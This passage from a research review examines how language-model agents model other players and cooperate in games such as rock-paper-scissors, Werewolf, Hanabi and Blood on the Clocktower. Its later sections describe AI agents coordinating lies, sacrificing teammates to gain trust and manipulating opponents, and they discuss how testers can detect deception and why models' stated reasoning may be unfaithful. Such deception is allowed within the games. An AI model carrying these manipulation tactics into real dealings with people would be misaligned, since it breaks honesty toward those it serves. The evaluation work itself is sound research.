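| Energy | 0.76 (o4-mini) | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
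| Holiday | 0.80 (GPT-4o) | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Island | 0.85 (Grok 3) | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The best language model beat both classical methods on two topics, tied with Scientist on two and lost on one. But picking the best of eight models after seeing the results overstates how well language models do. The average model was clearly better than Frequentist only on the car topic. These rankings don't support Kuru and colleagues' claim that language models generally did better on most topics.

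The models did better at estimating how much each deal was worth to the negotiator. On four of the five topics, the most accurate model had a smaller typical error than both classical methods. On the car topic, where values ran from 0 to 1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an error of 0.13 and Scientist had an error of 0.21. On the energy topic, Scientist was more accurate, with an error of 0.13 against 0.21 for the best models.

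Even these models, which date from 2025 or earlier, could infer a good part of a stranger's preferences from a few offers without special training. But the prompt included much the same assumptions that the classical methods use: early offers reflect what a negotiator wants, and the issues on which offers rarely change are the important ones. The programs they observed were also designed to make concessions in a human-like way and were not instructed to mislead anyone about their preferences. The test shows that models can apply a sensible rule to mostly honest evidence. It doesn't show whether they would find the rule themselves, or make better offers once they knew what the other side wanted.

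## Testing whether an agent acts on its beliefs

An accurate belief about another player helps an agent only if it changes the agent's moves. To test whether it does, researchers measure how well the agent predicts other players and how well it plays, then work out how well a sensible player would have done with the same predictions.

### Prediction loss and regret

Riemer and colleagues define both measures for an agent that plays T rounds with one or more others. The loss for literal theory of mind is

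loss = D(φ(a₁, …, a_T), φ(â₁, …, â_T))

Here a₁ to a_T are the moves the others made, and â₁ to â_T are the moves the agent predicted. The function φ turns a list of moves into whatever the tester wants the agent to predict, such as a goal, an intention or a belief. D is the distance between φ's output for the actual moves and its output for the predicted moves. In the paper's experiments, φ leaves the moves unchanged and D is the percentage of moves the agent predicted incorrectly.

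The regret for functional theory of mind is

regret = (r*₁ − r₁) + (r*₂ − r₂) + … + (r*_T − r_T)

where r₁ is the agent's reward in round 1 and r*₁ is the reward that the best response to the same players would have earned in that round. The best response is judged over all T rounds, so it may give up some reward early on. Predictions don't appear in this formula at all. In complicated games nobody knows the best response, but a tester can compare agents by total reward instead, since this differs from regret only by a constant.

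Neither number shows whether an agent's predictions guide its play, so Riemer and colleagues also calculate the regret of an imaginary player who always makes the most profitable move given the agent's predictions. If this player's regret is low and the agent's own regret is high, the agent made useful predictions but didn't act on them. If both are high, the predictions were poor.

In rock-paper-scissors, the imaginary player's regret can be calculated from the accuracy of the predictions. Suppose the opponent always plays rock. A player who expects paper will play scissors and lose, for a regret of 2. One who expects scissors will play rock and tie, for a regret of 1. If the two errors are equally common, a wrong prediction adds 1.5 to regret on average. An agent that predicts 96.8% of moves correctly would have an average regret of 0.032 × 1.5, or 0.048 per round, if it acted on its predictions.

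### A hundred rounds against an opponent that never changes its move

Riemer and colleagues first ran the test on open models from 2023. Each opponent played one randomly chosen move for all 100 rounds. Random play has a regret of 1.0 per round against such an opponent.

| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
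| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |

Llama-2 70B correctly predicted about 97% of its opponent's moves but played no better than chance. The counting program predicts from the frequency of past moves and learns by trial which of its own moves score well. It started without the payoff table, which the language models had in their prompts.

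The high accuracy is weaker evidence of opponent modelling than it looks. Llama-2 70B continues text, and after a long list of rounds in which the opponent played rock, "rock" is the obvious next word. When Riemer and colleagues rephrased the request as a question, Mixtral's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%. A model that can only continue the list may have no belief to use when choosing a move.

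Riemer and colleagues tested this possibility by giving models the prediction. Mixtral's regret rose from 0.542 to 0.643 when its own prediction was included in the prompt. They then told Llama-3 70B the opponent's actual next move and stressed that it should maximise its reward. The model still lost 0.153 per round, almost twice as much as the counting program. It only had to pick the move that beats a known move, so an inability to predict the opponent cannot explain this failure.

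### What later models do

A small reasoning model did much better against the same opponents. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, had a regret of 0.074, slightly below the counting program's. But against a tit-for-tat-style opponent, which responds to the agent's play, its regret was 0.906, compared with 0.224 for the counting program. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it predicted 88.9% of a tit-for-tat-style partner's moves but lost 4.789 points per round. It would have lost 0.945 points per round if it had acted on its predictions.

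In rock-paper-scissors, the best models no longer have Llama-2's trouble exploiting an opponent that always plays rock. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports on 300-round games against 15 programs, with 20 games per program for each model. Some of the programs react to recent play, for example by choosing the move that beats the opponent's last one, and follow their rule 90% of the time. Without any special scaffold, the frontier models won more often than people did and beat more complex programs.

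The same researchers used an automated search to find short formulas that reproduce each player's choices, and concluded that frontier models keep more sophisticated models of their opponents than people do. That conclusion is less well supported than the win rates. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) point out in *Beyond Successful Play* that fitting a formula to a player's choices doesn't establish that the player computes anything like it.

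In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play games with two actions, A and B, against an opponent who chose each action with a fixed probability. They trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model, to estimate the opponent's probabilities from the language model's internal activations. A best response to this decoded belief would have scored higher than the model's own play in about 95% of 1,000 games. Best responses to the beliefs that the models stated in words would also have scored higher than their actual play.

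The 95% figure overstates the problem because it counts any shortfall, however small. A model that gives the right action a probability of 0.99 still earns slightly less than one that always takes it. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama 3.1 70B captured only 34.4% of the possible gain over random play.

Some of that loss has little to do with beliefs. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, and if they drew each one independently, then in half of all games one action gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. In the sample prompt they publish, B yields 9.6 or 7.9 and A yields 4.2 or 4.4, so a player can choose correctly without predicting the opponent's move. The models also had a bias towards the letter A. They often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but a much lower one when it was labelled B. Listing B first didn't remove the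 bias.

These models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, which makes comparing payoffs harder. Sobotka and colleagues also tested newer closed models and found a smaller gap. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap largely disappeared in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three.

### Supplying the belief

A tester can give an agent the correct belief to find out whether it fails at inferring the belief or at using it. Xie and colleagues did this with a game of hide-and-seek in which each player chooses one of two options. The seeker wins if the choices match, and the hider wins if they differ. The opponents are programs that learn from the agent's moves and store an estimated probability that the agent will choose each option. The researchers therefore know exactly what an opponent believes about the agent and how likely the opponent is to choose each option next.

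After reading records of six matches, GPT-5.4 chose the better option in 36 of 54 decisions (66.7%) when it used its own estimate of the opponent's belief, and in 52 of 54 (96.3%) when it was given the true belief. In a separate set of 24 matches, its estimates of the opponent's belief had a mean squared error of 0.027, about twice the 0.013 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

Xie and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 shuffled beliefs, which look the same but belong to other decisions. Compared with true beliefs, its regret per decision was 0.296 higher with shuffled beliefs and 0.187 higher with its own estimates. GPT-5.4 did worse with shuffled beliefs than with its own, so it was responding to their content. Its weakness in this game was inference, whereas Llama-3 70B had failed even when it knew the opponent's move. However, the sample is small, and the step from belief to action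 is short because a hider who expects the seeker to choose one option will tend to choose the other.

An agent can also follow its forecasts when they are inaccurate. Xie and colleagues describe a version of Qwen2.5-7B, trained by reinforcement learning, whose answers were over 99% consistent from one part to the next but whose forecasts were less accurate than a constant guess.

Requiring a forecast before each move does not reliably solve the problem. GPT-5.4, run without extended reasoning, gained 9.0 points per 50-round match as the hider when it had to write down the opponent's strategy and next move, and the best reply, before moving. It gained 1.7 as the seeker, which could be chance. Against a program that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones, the older Qwen2.5-32B scored about 27 points lower as the seeker and 32 lower as the hider when it had to forecast, though an ambiguous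 instruction may have contributed to the hider's drop.

In some tests described as functional, the model never chooses a move. In *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026), a model reads a description of a person's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge and trust, then picks which of four continuations of a conversation fits. Most of the 14 models scored around or below the 25% expected from guessing, although most could infer the mental states themselves from a conversation at least 80% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, choosing the right continuation about 83% of the time. The test may be hard and useful, but under the definitions above it measures literal theory of mind, because the model only predicts what other people will say. *Observer, Not Player* (2025) also measures literal theory of mind, because o3 and two other models watched rock-paper-scissors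 and inferred the players' strategies without playing.

### A belief tracker for Werewolf

Most games offer no exact record of what the other players believe or will do. Gao and colleagues therefore built a separate program to keep beliefs for each Werewolf agent, using only what that agent could see, and compared the agent's moves with them. The program works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that a player has a certain role. After each event it calculates

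new log-odds = old log-odds + weight × direction × credibility

The weight depends on the type of event, the direction depends on whether the event makes the role more or less likely, and the credibility depends on how much the agent trusts the source. Suppose an agent gives player 5 a 3/8 chance of being a wolf, which is a log-odds of −0.51. Someone then claims to be the seer and says that player 5 is a wolf. With weight 1, direction +1 and credibility 0.5, the log-odds rise to −0.01 and the probability rises to about 0.50. With credibility 0.1, the probability would rise only to 0.40. Gao and colleagues set these factors by hand, so the results are reasonable estimates rather than exact probabilities.

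The audit covers 1,080 games, all with deepseek-chat. In some conditions, the agents' prompts included a summary of the tracker's beliefs, with a note that it was a subjective signal and not the truth. The table shows the four main conditions.

| Who saw the tracker | Games | Village-side wins | Top suspect really was a wolf | Agent's target was the top suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 20.5% | – | – |
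| Everybody | 200 | 39.0% | 68.6% | 20.7% |
| Village side only | 150 | 25.3% | 49.3% | 37.0% |
| Wolves only | 150 | 31.3% | 89.9% | 9.2% |

The first two conditions used the same 200 seeds. The village side won on 58 of them only with the tracker and on 21 only without it, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But the gain may be smaller than 18.5 points. When Gao and colleagues repeated the "everybody" condition with more games running at once, the village side won 30% of 100 games.

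Gao and colleagues give three reasons for rejecting the obvious explanation that the tracker helped villagers find wolves. Agents chose the tracker's top suspect only about 21% of the time. Giving the tracker to the wolves alone seemed to help the village more than giving it to the village alone. Finally, the prompt in the "nobody" condition still had the structure of a prompt about beliefs, with the contents removed, so those agents may have played worse than they would have with a prompt written for play without a tracker.

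The 21% figure is less damaging than it sounds, because it combines both sides. A wolf knows its teammates, so its top suspect will usually be one of them, and it has good reason to leave that player alone. In the conditions where only one side saw the tracker, the village side followed it 37% of the time and the wolves 9%. The measure also misses subtler effects, such as an agent ruling out a suspect or speaking more cautiously. The tracker also gave the village side little useful guidance, because the village side's top suspect was a wolf 49% of the time, compared with 37.5% for a random pick from the other eight players at the start.

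The comparison between the two sides is also uncertain, because the gap between 25.3% and 31.3% is six points and the margin of error is about ten. The village did 10.8 points better when only the wolves had the tracker than when nobody did, and this result is harder to dismiss because its margin of error is about nine. The tracker told the wolves mostly what they already knew, so perhaps the extra text distracted them or changed how they spoke. The study made several comparisons, so the result could also be due to chance.

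The witches' use of poison suggests one way the tracker might help without agents following it. Witches used their poison in 29 games when no player had the tracker and in 11 when every player did. They poisoned a wolf seven times in each condition, but the number of good players they poisoned fell from 22 to four. The witches may simply have become more cautious, and poisonings are too rare to explain the whole difference in wins.

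Gao and colleagues also tried telling agents more forcefully to follow the top suspect. Agreement rose only from 25% to 28%, and village-side wins went from 41.2% to 36.2%, a drop within the margin of error for 80 games per condition. They name two experiments that would help identify the cause. One would shuffle the tracker's beliefs while keeping the prompt the same, as Xie and colleagues did in hide-and-seek. The other would run agents on a prompt that never mentioned beliefs.

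### Mistakes, justified overrides and deception

When an agent acts against a belief, it may be making a mistake, using information that the belief leaves out, or trying to deceive somebody. Gao and colleagues propose these three categories but have not yet labelled their games with them, so nobody knows how common each one is in those games.

Before classifying a deviation, a tester should work out how much it reduced the agent's chance of being right, according to the agent's own beliefs. If the two leading suspects have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38, voting for the second reduces that chance by only 2 percentage points. If they have 0.80 and 0.20, the reduction is 60 points, and the tester should look for an explanation. An agent can also use its beliefs systematically and still often vote for someone other than its top suspect. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic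 failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) analyses agents that draw one theory of the opponent at random, in proportion to its probability, and play the best response to it. Under certain assumptions, such agents learn to best-respond over a long repeated game. A Werewolf agent that chose its votes this way would vote for a top suspect with a probability of 0.40 only 40% of the time.

Testers can often find mistakes by replaying a position with irrelevant details changed. If renaming the players or reordering the list changes the vote, the agent was responding to the labels, as Llama 3.1 70B did with the letter A.

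A justified override depends on something the agent knew that the tracker's belief didn't reflect, such as a contradiction between two speeches that the tracker has no rule for. Removing that information from the prompt should make the override disappear. The tester can then check many such cases against the true roles. If the overrides were justified, the agent's targets should be wolves more often than the tracker's suspects. A single case proves little, because a well-reasoned vote can still hit a villager.

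To recognise deception, the tester needs to know which side the agent is on and who can see its actions. A wolf knows its teammate's role but may vote against them to look innocent, particularly if the teammate is going to lose the vote anyway. The tester can replay the position with a secret ballot, so that the vote can't affect how the wolf looks to other players. If the wolf then votes to protect its teammate, its original vote was probably meant to mislead them. The plan may also appear in the wolf's private reasoning, but Riemer and colleagues warn that models can give convincing explanations that have little to do with how they reached a decision.

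Lin and Hou (2026) report in *Readable Minds* that poker agents developed detailed models of their opponents only when they had a memory that lasted between hands, and that these agents departed from equilibrium play. Such departures can be exploitation or just bad play, so a tester has to check whether the departures earned more against those particular opponents than equilibrium play would have.

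### Playing well without an explicit prediction

The tests so far require an agent to form a prediction and use it, but Riemer and colleagues think it is enough for the agent to adapt well. They point to reinforcement learning, where some programs build an explicit model of their surroundings and others only learn which actions lead to reward, yet both kinds can represent the same behaviour.

The DeepSeek model is their best example. Against opponents that never changed their move, it had a regret of 0.074 but correctly predicted only 63.7% of moves when asked. Acting on those predictions would have given it a regret of 0.544 per round. Sobotka and colleagues found something similar in Llama 3.1 70B. In one condition, the model had to work out which of two payoff tables an opponent was using. It chose the best response for the opponent's actual table 94% of the time, even though this was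 the condition in which the table was hardest to recover from the model's activations or its answers.

Many prediction errors also don't change the right move. In hide-and-seek, a seeker should make the same choice whether it thinks the hider will pick an option with probability 0.55 or 0.95. After Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on good moves, it did better in both roles against one of the learning opponents, but its forecasts still had a mean squared error of 0.131, worse than the 0.052 from always guessing 50%.

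Riemer and colleagues are right that regret is the measure to use for how well an agent will do against a known set of players. Low regret is weaker evidence of how it will do against anyone else. A player that keeps repeating whatever won last time will soon beat an opponent that always plays rock. If the opponent instead copies the player's previous move, as tit-for-tat does, the same habit ties every round. Its regret is 1.0, because playing the move that beats one's own last move would win every round. The DeepSeek model's regret of 0.906 against the tit-for-tat-style opponent is consistent with such a habit, but the regret alone can't confirm it.

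## Measuring collaboration with teammates

Regret can measure an agent's play with teammates as well as against opponents. But teammates share one result, which doesn't show whether they helped each other. Two strong players who ignore each other can beat two weaker players who cooperate well. A test of collaboration therefore needs some measure besides winning, and the right one depends on what the teammates know about one another.

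| What the teammates know | Example | What to score besides winning |
|---|---|---|
| They know their partner and share a goal, but each sees different information | Hanabi; the spymaster and operative in Codenames | How often a clue leads the partner to do what the clue-giver intended |
| They are an open team playing against another open team | Guandan, a card game for two pairs | How much the score falls when an equally strong stranger replaces one partner |
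| They are a secret team and know one another | The evil team in Blood on the Clocktower | How many privately agreed plans they carry out, and whether their lies stay consistent |
| They are a majority but don't know who else belongs to it | The good team in Blood on the Clocktower, Werewolf or Avalon | How often their votes agree, and how often the shared target is really on the other side |

### Self-play scores and new partners

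The most informative experiment for partners with a shared goal is cross-play, which pairs every agent with every other agent and records each pair's score in a table. In this invented example, three agents play two-player Hanabi, where a perfect score is 25.

| | With A | With B | With C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 24 | 4 | 9 |
| Agent B | 4 | 23 | 8 |
| Agent C | 9 | 8 | 19 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the self-play scores, which average 22. The other pairings average 7. C does best with new partners, averaging 8.5, compared with 6.5 for A and 6 for B. A tester who ran only self-play would rank C last and call all three agents good at Hanabi.

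Competent agents can produce a table like this if they follow different conventions. Suppose A has learned that a colour hint means "play your newest card", while B has learned that it means "discard your oldest card". When A gives B a colour hint, B keeps the playable card and discards its oldest card, which the team may need. When B gives A a colour hint, A plays its newest card, which may not fit on any stack. Three misplays end the game, so a single mismatched convention can ruin the score.

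An agent picks up many such conventions in training. If there are ten, each with two options that are equally good under the rules, two agents trained separately will agree on five on average, and on all ten in only one pairing out of 1,024.

Agents trained on recorded games can still coordinate poorly with unfamiliar partners, even if the recorded players are good. Mirakhor trained Hanabi agents on two sets of recordings, one of medium-level play and one of expert play. In both cases, self-play scores stayed high but cross-play scores dropped sharply, because the agents had adopted the conventions of their particular data.

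Mirakhor's remedy, a training method called BEACON, has four steps:

1. A program sorts the recorded games into groups that seem to follow different conventions.
2. A specialist agent learns to play each group's way.
3. A further agent learns to play well with all the specialists.
4. That agent then practises in new games. It uses beliefs about the hidden cards to simulate what would have happened if the cards had been different, and learns from those simulations too.

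BEACON had the best cross-play scores of the methods compared after fewer than 6 billion steps of training play, while two of the others needed 20 billion or more. Mirakhor also had people play with BEACON, and they scored about as well as with a leading method that learns entirely from new games. The human test matters because an agent can do well in cross-play by learning the habits of other programs, which people may not share.

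These were small networks trained only on Hanabi. Language models are trained on a great deal of human writing, including advice on how to play, so two models from different companies may share conventions that two separately trained Hanabi agents would not. LLMArena's Hanabi games, from early 2024, don't test this because each model played with a copy of itself.

Newer evidence comes from Overcooked, where players can see the whole kitchen and are mainly uncertain about what their partner will do. In a study by Chirra and colleagues, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored as well with programs from other runs as with copies of themselves. This is a good result, but the same model wrote all the partners, and it may make the same arbitrary choice every time. A harder test would pair programs written by different companies' models.

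In *Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning*, Jing, Li and colleagues paired language models with unfamiliar partners and had them learn about each partner during play. One model predicts the partner's next action from examples of what the partner did in earlier situations. Another predicts how the kitchen will change and how many points the pair will earn. The agent uses these predictions to simulate several possible futures for each action it could take now, choosing its own later actions at random. It then takes the action with the highest average reward.

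Using open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, this agent generally outperformed both specially trained agents and other language-model agents. Its partners included programs that imitate human players. More simulation improved its results. Jing and colleagues also measured how often the agent correctly predicted its partner's actions, which helps a tester distinguish a bad prediction from a bad plan. Because the agent plans by ordinary search, the result is stronger evidence for the whole scaffold than for a small model's unaided judgement.

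### Whether the partner understood the clue

A cross-play score shows that a pair failed but not which partner was at fault. In Codenames, a tester can find out by privately asking the spymaster, before the operative guesses, which words it has in mind. In the MindGames competition, the clue "metal 3" led to two correct guesses and an invalid third. If both correct guesses were among the three words the spymaster meant, the clue was two-thirds successful, and the invalid guess could be a formatting error.

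The next step is to give the same clues to several operatives. If one operative finds 80% of the intended words and another finds 50%, the clues must be usable, and the second operative is worse at interpreting them. If every operative finds about 50%, the spymaster is probably giving poor clues. Win rates don't separate these two failures, and in that competition they also depended on avoiding illegal clues.

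In Hanabi, a partner might make the right move even without a hint, so the tester also has to compare the partner's moves with and without it. The tester asks the player giving the hint what it wants the partner to do, then replays the partner's turn under both conditions. If the partner makes the intended move 70% of the time with the hint and 55% without it, the hint raised the rate by 15 points. LLMArena counts hints, discards and plays, but these counts can't show whether a hint changed what the partner did.

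### Open teams: Guandan and Diplomacy

Guandan is a Chinese card game in which two pairs race to get rid of their cards. Partners can't talk, so they have to cooperate through the cards they play. In *Evaluating and Enhancing LLMs Agent Based on Theory of Mind in Guandan*, Yim, Chan and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same language model play as partners for 40 games against each of three kinds of opponent: random players, rule-based players and DanZero+, a trained program that plays at a human level.

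The study compared three prompts. With the simplest, the model planned without considering what the other players were doing. The first-order prompt asked it to infer the other players' cards and strategies from their past moves. The second-order prompt also asked it to consider what they believed about its intentions. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's scores. A positive score means that its pair did better than the opponents.

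| Prompt | Random players | Rule-based players | DanZero+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning about others | +3.78 | +2.98 | −2.97 |
| First-order | +4.00 | +3.32 | −3.14 |
| Second-order | +4.00 | +3.40 | −0.88 |

Yim and colleagues describe the best version of GPT-4 as comparable to the trained program, DanZero+. It still lost to DanZero+ on average, though by much less than with the earlier prompt. The same change of prompt improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's score against DanZero+ only from −3.40 to −3.00.

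GPT-4 also had a lot of help choosing its moves. A player can have more than 80 legal moves in Guandan, and the language models nearly always picked one of the first seven on the list. Yim and colleagues therefore added a trained program, built on an earlier version of DanZero, to score the moves and pass only the best few to the model. GPT-4 had this shortlist with all three prompts, so it can't explain the difference between them, but it makes the scores a poor measure of how well GPT-4 plays Guandan by itself.

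We also can't tell how much of the improvement came from teamwork. The prompts combined questions about the partner and the opponents, so GPT-4 may have become better at blocking opponents but no better at helping its partner. Prompting about the partner alone would help separate the two, as would switching partners. If a pair scores +2, but only +0.5 after an equally strong stranger replaces one partner, then the partners' familiarity with each other added about 1.5 points.

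Diplomacy is a board game in which seven rival powers negotiate alliances and can break them. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* credits Cicero, Meta's 2022 Diplomacy program, with human-level play. Cicero used a language model for its messages and a planning system for its moves, so its success could have come mostly from good moves. Wongkamjan and colleagues examined this in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), using two dozen games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed the people but had trouble with persuasion and deception, and the researchers concluded that it relied on strategy more than on cooperation. Neither result reflects the abilities of current models, but a benchmark that reports only wins still doesn't show how much an agent's success depends on cooperation.

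### Secret teams in Blood on the Clocktower

The evil players in Blood on the Clocktower can collaborate more easily than most teams because they know one another and can talk in private. In an earlier informal test of a few dozen games, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus made little use of this when playing evil, and mostly wrote plans for themselves. The Demon learns three good roles that nobody holds, which are therefore safe to claim, but it didn't pass them on to its minions. The Spy, a minion who sees everyone's role, didn't tell the Demon which good players were the most dangerous.

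The tester then added advice to the prompt to send private messages and share the safe roles. The evil players did only this, and the Spy still did not share its information. So the models could share information when told to, but they seldom did so unprompted.

Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, describes much better teamwork. Patel, a podcaster, spent about $20,000 on 386 games in which copies of one model formed the good team and copies of another formed the evil team. In one game, GPT-6 Astra played evil against Claude Opus 5.5:

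1. The Demon, a player named Harper, claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that receives information about who might be evil.
2. Harper's teammate Alex was the Baron, a minion whose power still helps the evil team after his death. Alex suggested in a private message that Harper accuse him. He wrote that he was "expendable, especially if an Undertaker can see Baron and bolster Harper".
3. Harper accused Alex, and the good players executed him.
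4. The Undertaker, a good player who learns the role of whoever the village executes, found that Alex had been the Baron. The Undertaker announced this and concluded that Harper's information was real.
5. Harper became the most trusted player at the table, killed good players night after night, and won the game for evil.

This is much stronger evidence of teamwork than the win alone. The plan was written down before the accusation, the Demon carried it out, and the good players reacted as Alex had predicted. Alex also had to reason about a player he had not identified. He didn't know whether there was an Undertaker, but he saw that an Undertaker's honest report would make Harper's lie more believable.

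It's less clear that the good players made a mistake. Suppose they thought there was a 70% chance that Harper was honest, and that an honest Investigator would always name a real minion. If a lying Demon would name its own minion only 10% of the time, then seeing Harper name a real minion raises the chance that Harper was honest to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1), or 96%. If lying Demons do this half the time, the chance rises only to 82%, and if they always do it, the chance stays at 70%. The trick therefore works best when Demons rarely use it, and players who have seen it often should learn to give less weight to a correctly named minion.

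The Decoder reports a similar sacrifice in Foaster's Werewolf games in 2025, where a wolf gave up its own teammate to look more trustworthy. A wolf can do that without its teammate's agreement, but in Patel's example the player who was going to die proposed the plan, which makes it a joint one.

In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played evil against Claude Opus 4.6, and the good team had correctly identified the Demon. One minion, who knew she would become the new Demon if he died, joined the calls for his execution instead of defending him. She argued that if the game continued afterwards, the player who claimed to be the Saint must be lying and should be executed next. That player really was the Saint, a good character whose execution makes evil win immediately, and he accepted the deal. The Demon used his last words to support her plan.

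The minion was counting on the good players to forget that a game can continue after the Demon's death. She used a loss her team couldn't prevent as an argument against an innocent player. Good teams do sometimes make this kind of mistake. Clocktower Radio's leaderboard records 71 executions of the Saint in 1,560 games, which could account for up to 11% of evil's 629 wins, but it doesn't show how many of those executions an evil player engineered.

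Patel picked these two games because they were striking. To find out how well a model generally cooperates, a tester would count how often evil players propose a joint plan and how often they carry it out, then check whether they win more often when they do. According to *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), the project's website has the data for this, in 538 games with the full reasoning of every player.

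Clocktower Radio records one kind of sacrifice, in which the Demon kills itself at night and turns a minion into the new Demon. This happened 42 times in 1,560 games, or in less than 3% of them, across 27 models that are mostly older than GPT-6 Astra. The move makes sense only in some situations, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean poor teamwork.

### What the 430-point gap measures

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest rating in Patel's benchmark. It stands about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, so it should win about 92% of their games. Patel takes this as evidence that models have become much better within a few months at long-term coherence, coordination and strategic reasoning. The improvement over Claude Opus 4.6 is large, and since the games share one scaffold, a better scaffold can't be the explanation. (This is not true of the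 contrast with the earlier Claude test, which used different software and prompts.)

However, the rating combines play on both teams, which require different kinds of teamwork. Blanco reports that OpenAI's models lead because of their play on the good side, where they are more sceptical of isolated evidence. On the evil side, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are almost level. If so, the ratings measure how well models uncover conspiracies more than how well they run them, and the evidence that models can run one comes mainly from games like the two above.

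Clocktower Radio publishes separate win rates for good and evil, which also suggest that the two sides require distinct abilities. Across its 27 models, win rates range from 13% to 83% on the good side but only from 17% to 63% on the evil side. DeepSeek V3.2 and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast both win 37% of their games as evil, but Grok wins 67% as good and DeepSeek wins 13%. DeepSeek's opponents can't fully explain why it wins less often as good, because the mirrored games gave it the same opponents on both sides.

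Some models rank differently on the two benchmarks. According to Blanco, GPT-6 Astra is 580 points above GPT-5.4 in Patel's ratings, which puts GPT-5.4 about 150 points below Claude Opus 4.6. On Clocktower Radio, GPT-5.4 is 64 points above Claude Opus 4.6, even though it ran at a low reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.6 should win about 70% of games between the two models according to Patel's ratings, but about 41% according to Clocktower Radio's. Clocktower Radio's margins of error are 53 points for GPT-5.4 and 70 for Claude Opus 4.6, so its ratings can't establish which model is better. Still, a 150-point lead for Claude would be hard to reconcile with them.

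The scaffolds may account for part of this, since Clocktower Radio's possible-worlds step and compressed memory could help some models more than others. The pools of opponents also differ. Chance may also affect Patel's ratings. If 386 games were divided evenly among ten models, each would play about 77, and its win rate would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

A more serious limit for measuring teamwork is that both benchmarks fill each team with copies of one model, so they have measured only the diagonal of the cross-play table. When Alex suggested his own execution, the Demon he was writing to ran on the same model and would probably favour the same plans. A Demon running on Claude Opus 5.5 might have ignored the message, or defended Alex because he was a teammate. A tester could check this by keeping the good team fixed and comparing three evil teams: all Astra, all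 Opus 5.5, and a mixture. If the mixed team won much less often than both of the others, the models would be relying on habits that only their copies share.

The ratings also compare models only with each other, so they can't show how well GPT-6 Astra would play with experienced people. Patel writes that the games reveal both the strengths of current models and their limits in long-horizon strategy and reasoning. A tester who wants to compare models with people has to use other games. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (2025 thesis) compared language models with rule-based players and with records of human games in Secret Hitler, where a liberal majority faces a hidden fascist minority. It found that the models were better at conversation than at strategy. Those models are at least a year old, and Patel's results suggest that this ability can change a lot in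 a year.

### A majority that must find out whom to trust

Players on the good team have to work out who their teammates are before they can cooperate with them. Measuring how often they vote together can overstate how well they collaborate, because a team can agree for bad reasons. In one of the earlier games with Claude, a good player invented a rule about when a certain role receives true information. Three of her teammates accepted the rule and gave it as their reason for voting to execute a suspect. The suspect was the Demon, so the good team won, and a measure based on either wins or agreement would have counted the game as successful teamwork.

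A team can lose accuracy when its members copy each other. Suppose five good players have to choose between two suspects, and each has a 60% chance of choosing correctly. If they judge independently, the majority is right 68% of the time. If four of them follow whoever speaks first, the team is right only 60% of the time, even though all its votes agree. A tester should therefore record what each player believes before the discussion as well as how it votes afterwards.

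Copies of one model may be at a disadvantage on the good side, because they tend to accept the same arguments and make the same mistakes, so five copies may do little better than one. On a secret team, this similarity probably helps, because each member can predict what the others will do. Comparing them with mixed teams would show whether either effect is large.

The scaffold also affects how well a majority reasons together. In AmongUs-X, Mirakhor had the players debate in fixed stages. Without these stages, the crewmates' accuracy in ejecting impostors fell by 21.6 percentage points. A separate check on what players were about to say reduced the crewmates' rate of made-up claims from 26.3% to 7.8%, and their rate of merely repeating others from 24.9% to 8.4%. A benchmark without this scaffold may rate the same model as a much worse teammate.

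### Reputation over repeated games

*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* tests whether language models that play together repeatedly learn how the other players behave in each role, as people do. All 188 of its Avalon games used GPT-5.1. In the main experiment, five agents with fixed names played 50 games in a row. After each game, the software revealed everyone's role, and each agent wrote an assessment of its own play and observations about the others. In the next game, each agent could read its last three self-assessments and all its observations about each player.

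The agents used these memories in their discussions, referring to earlier games 105 times, for example to argue that a certain pair usually played conservatively. They also described players differently depending on the player's role. They called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he had been good and never after games in which he had been evil.

The descriptions are weak evidence that the agents had learned to recognise anyone's style. The agents wrote them after learning the roles, and "straightforward" is a natural word for someone who has just turned out to be honest. The evidence would be stronger if agents could use the descriptions to identify roles during later games. A tester could check this by eliciting the agents' beliefs with and without the memories and comparing the Brier scores.

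Reputation also seemed to affect who was chosen for quests. After 20 games, Alice and Diana had received the most positive descriptions and Bob and Eve the fewest. In games 21 to 50, Alice and Diana together had 150 places on approved teams, 46% more than the 103 for Bob and Eve. Leaving out the cases where players chose themselves reduced the gap to 38%.

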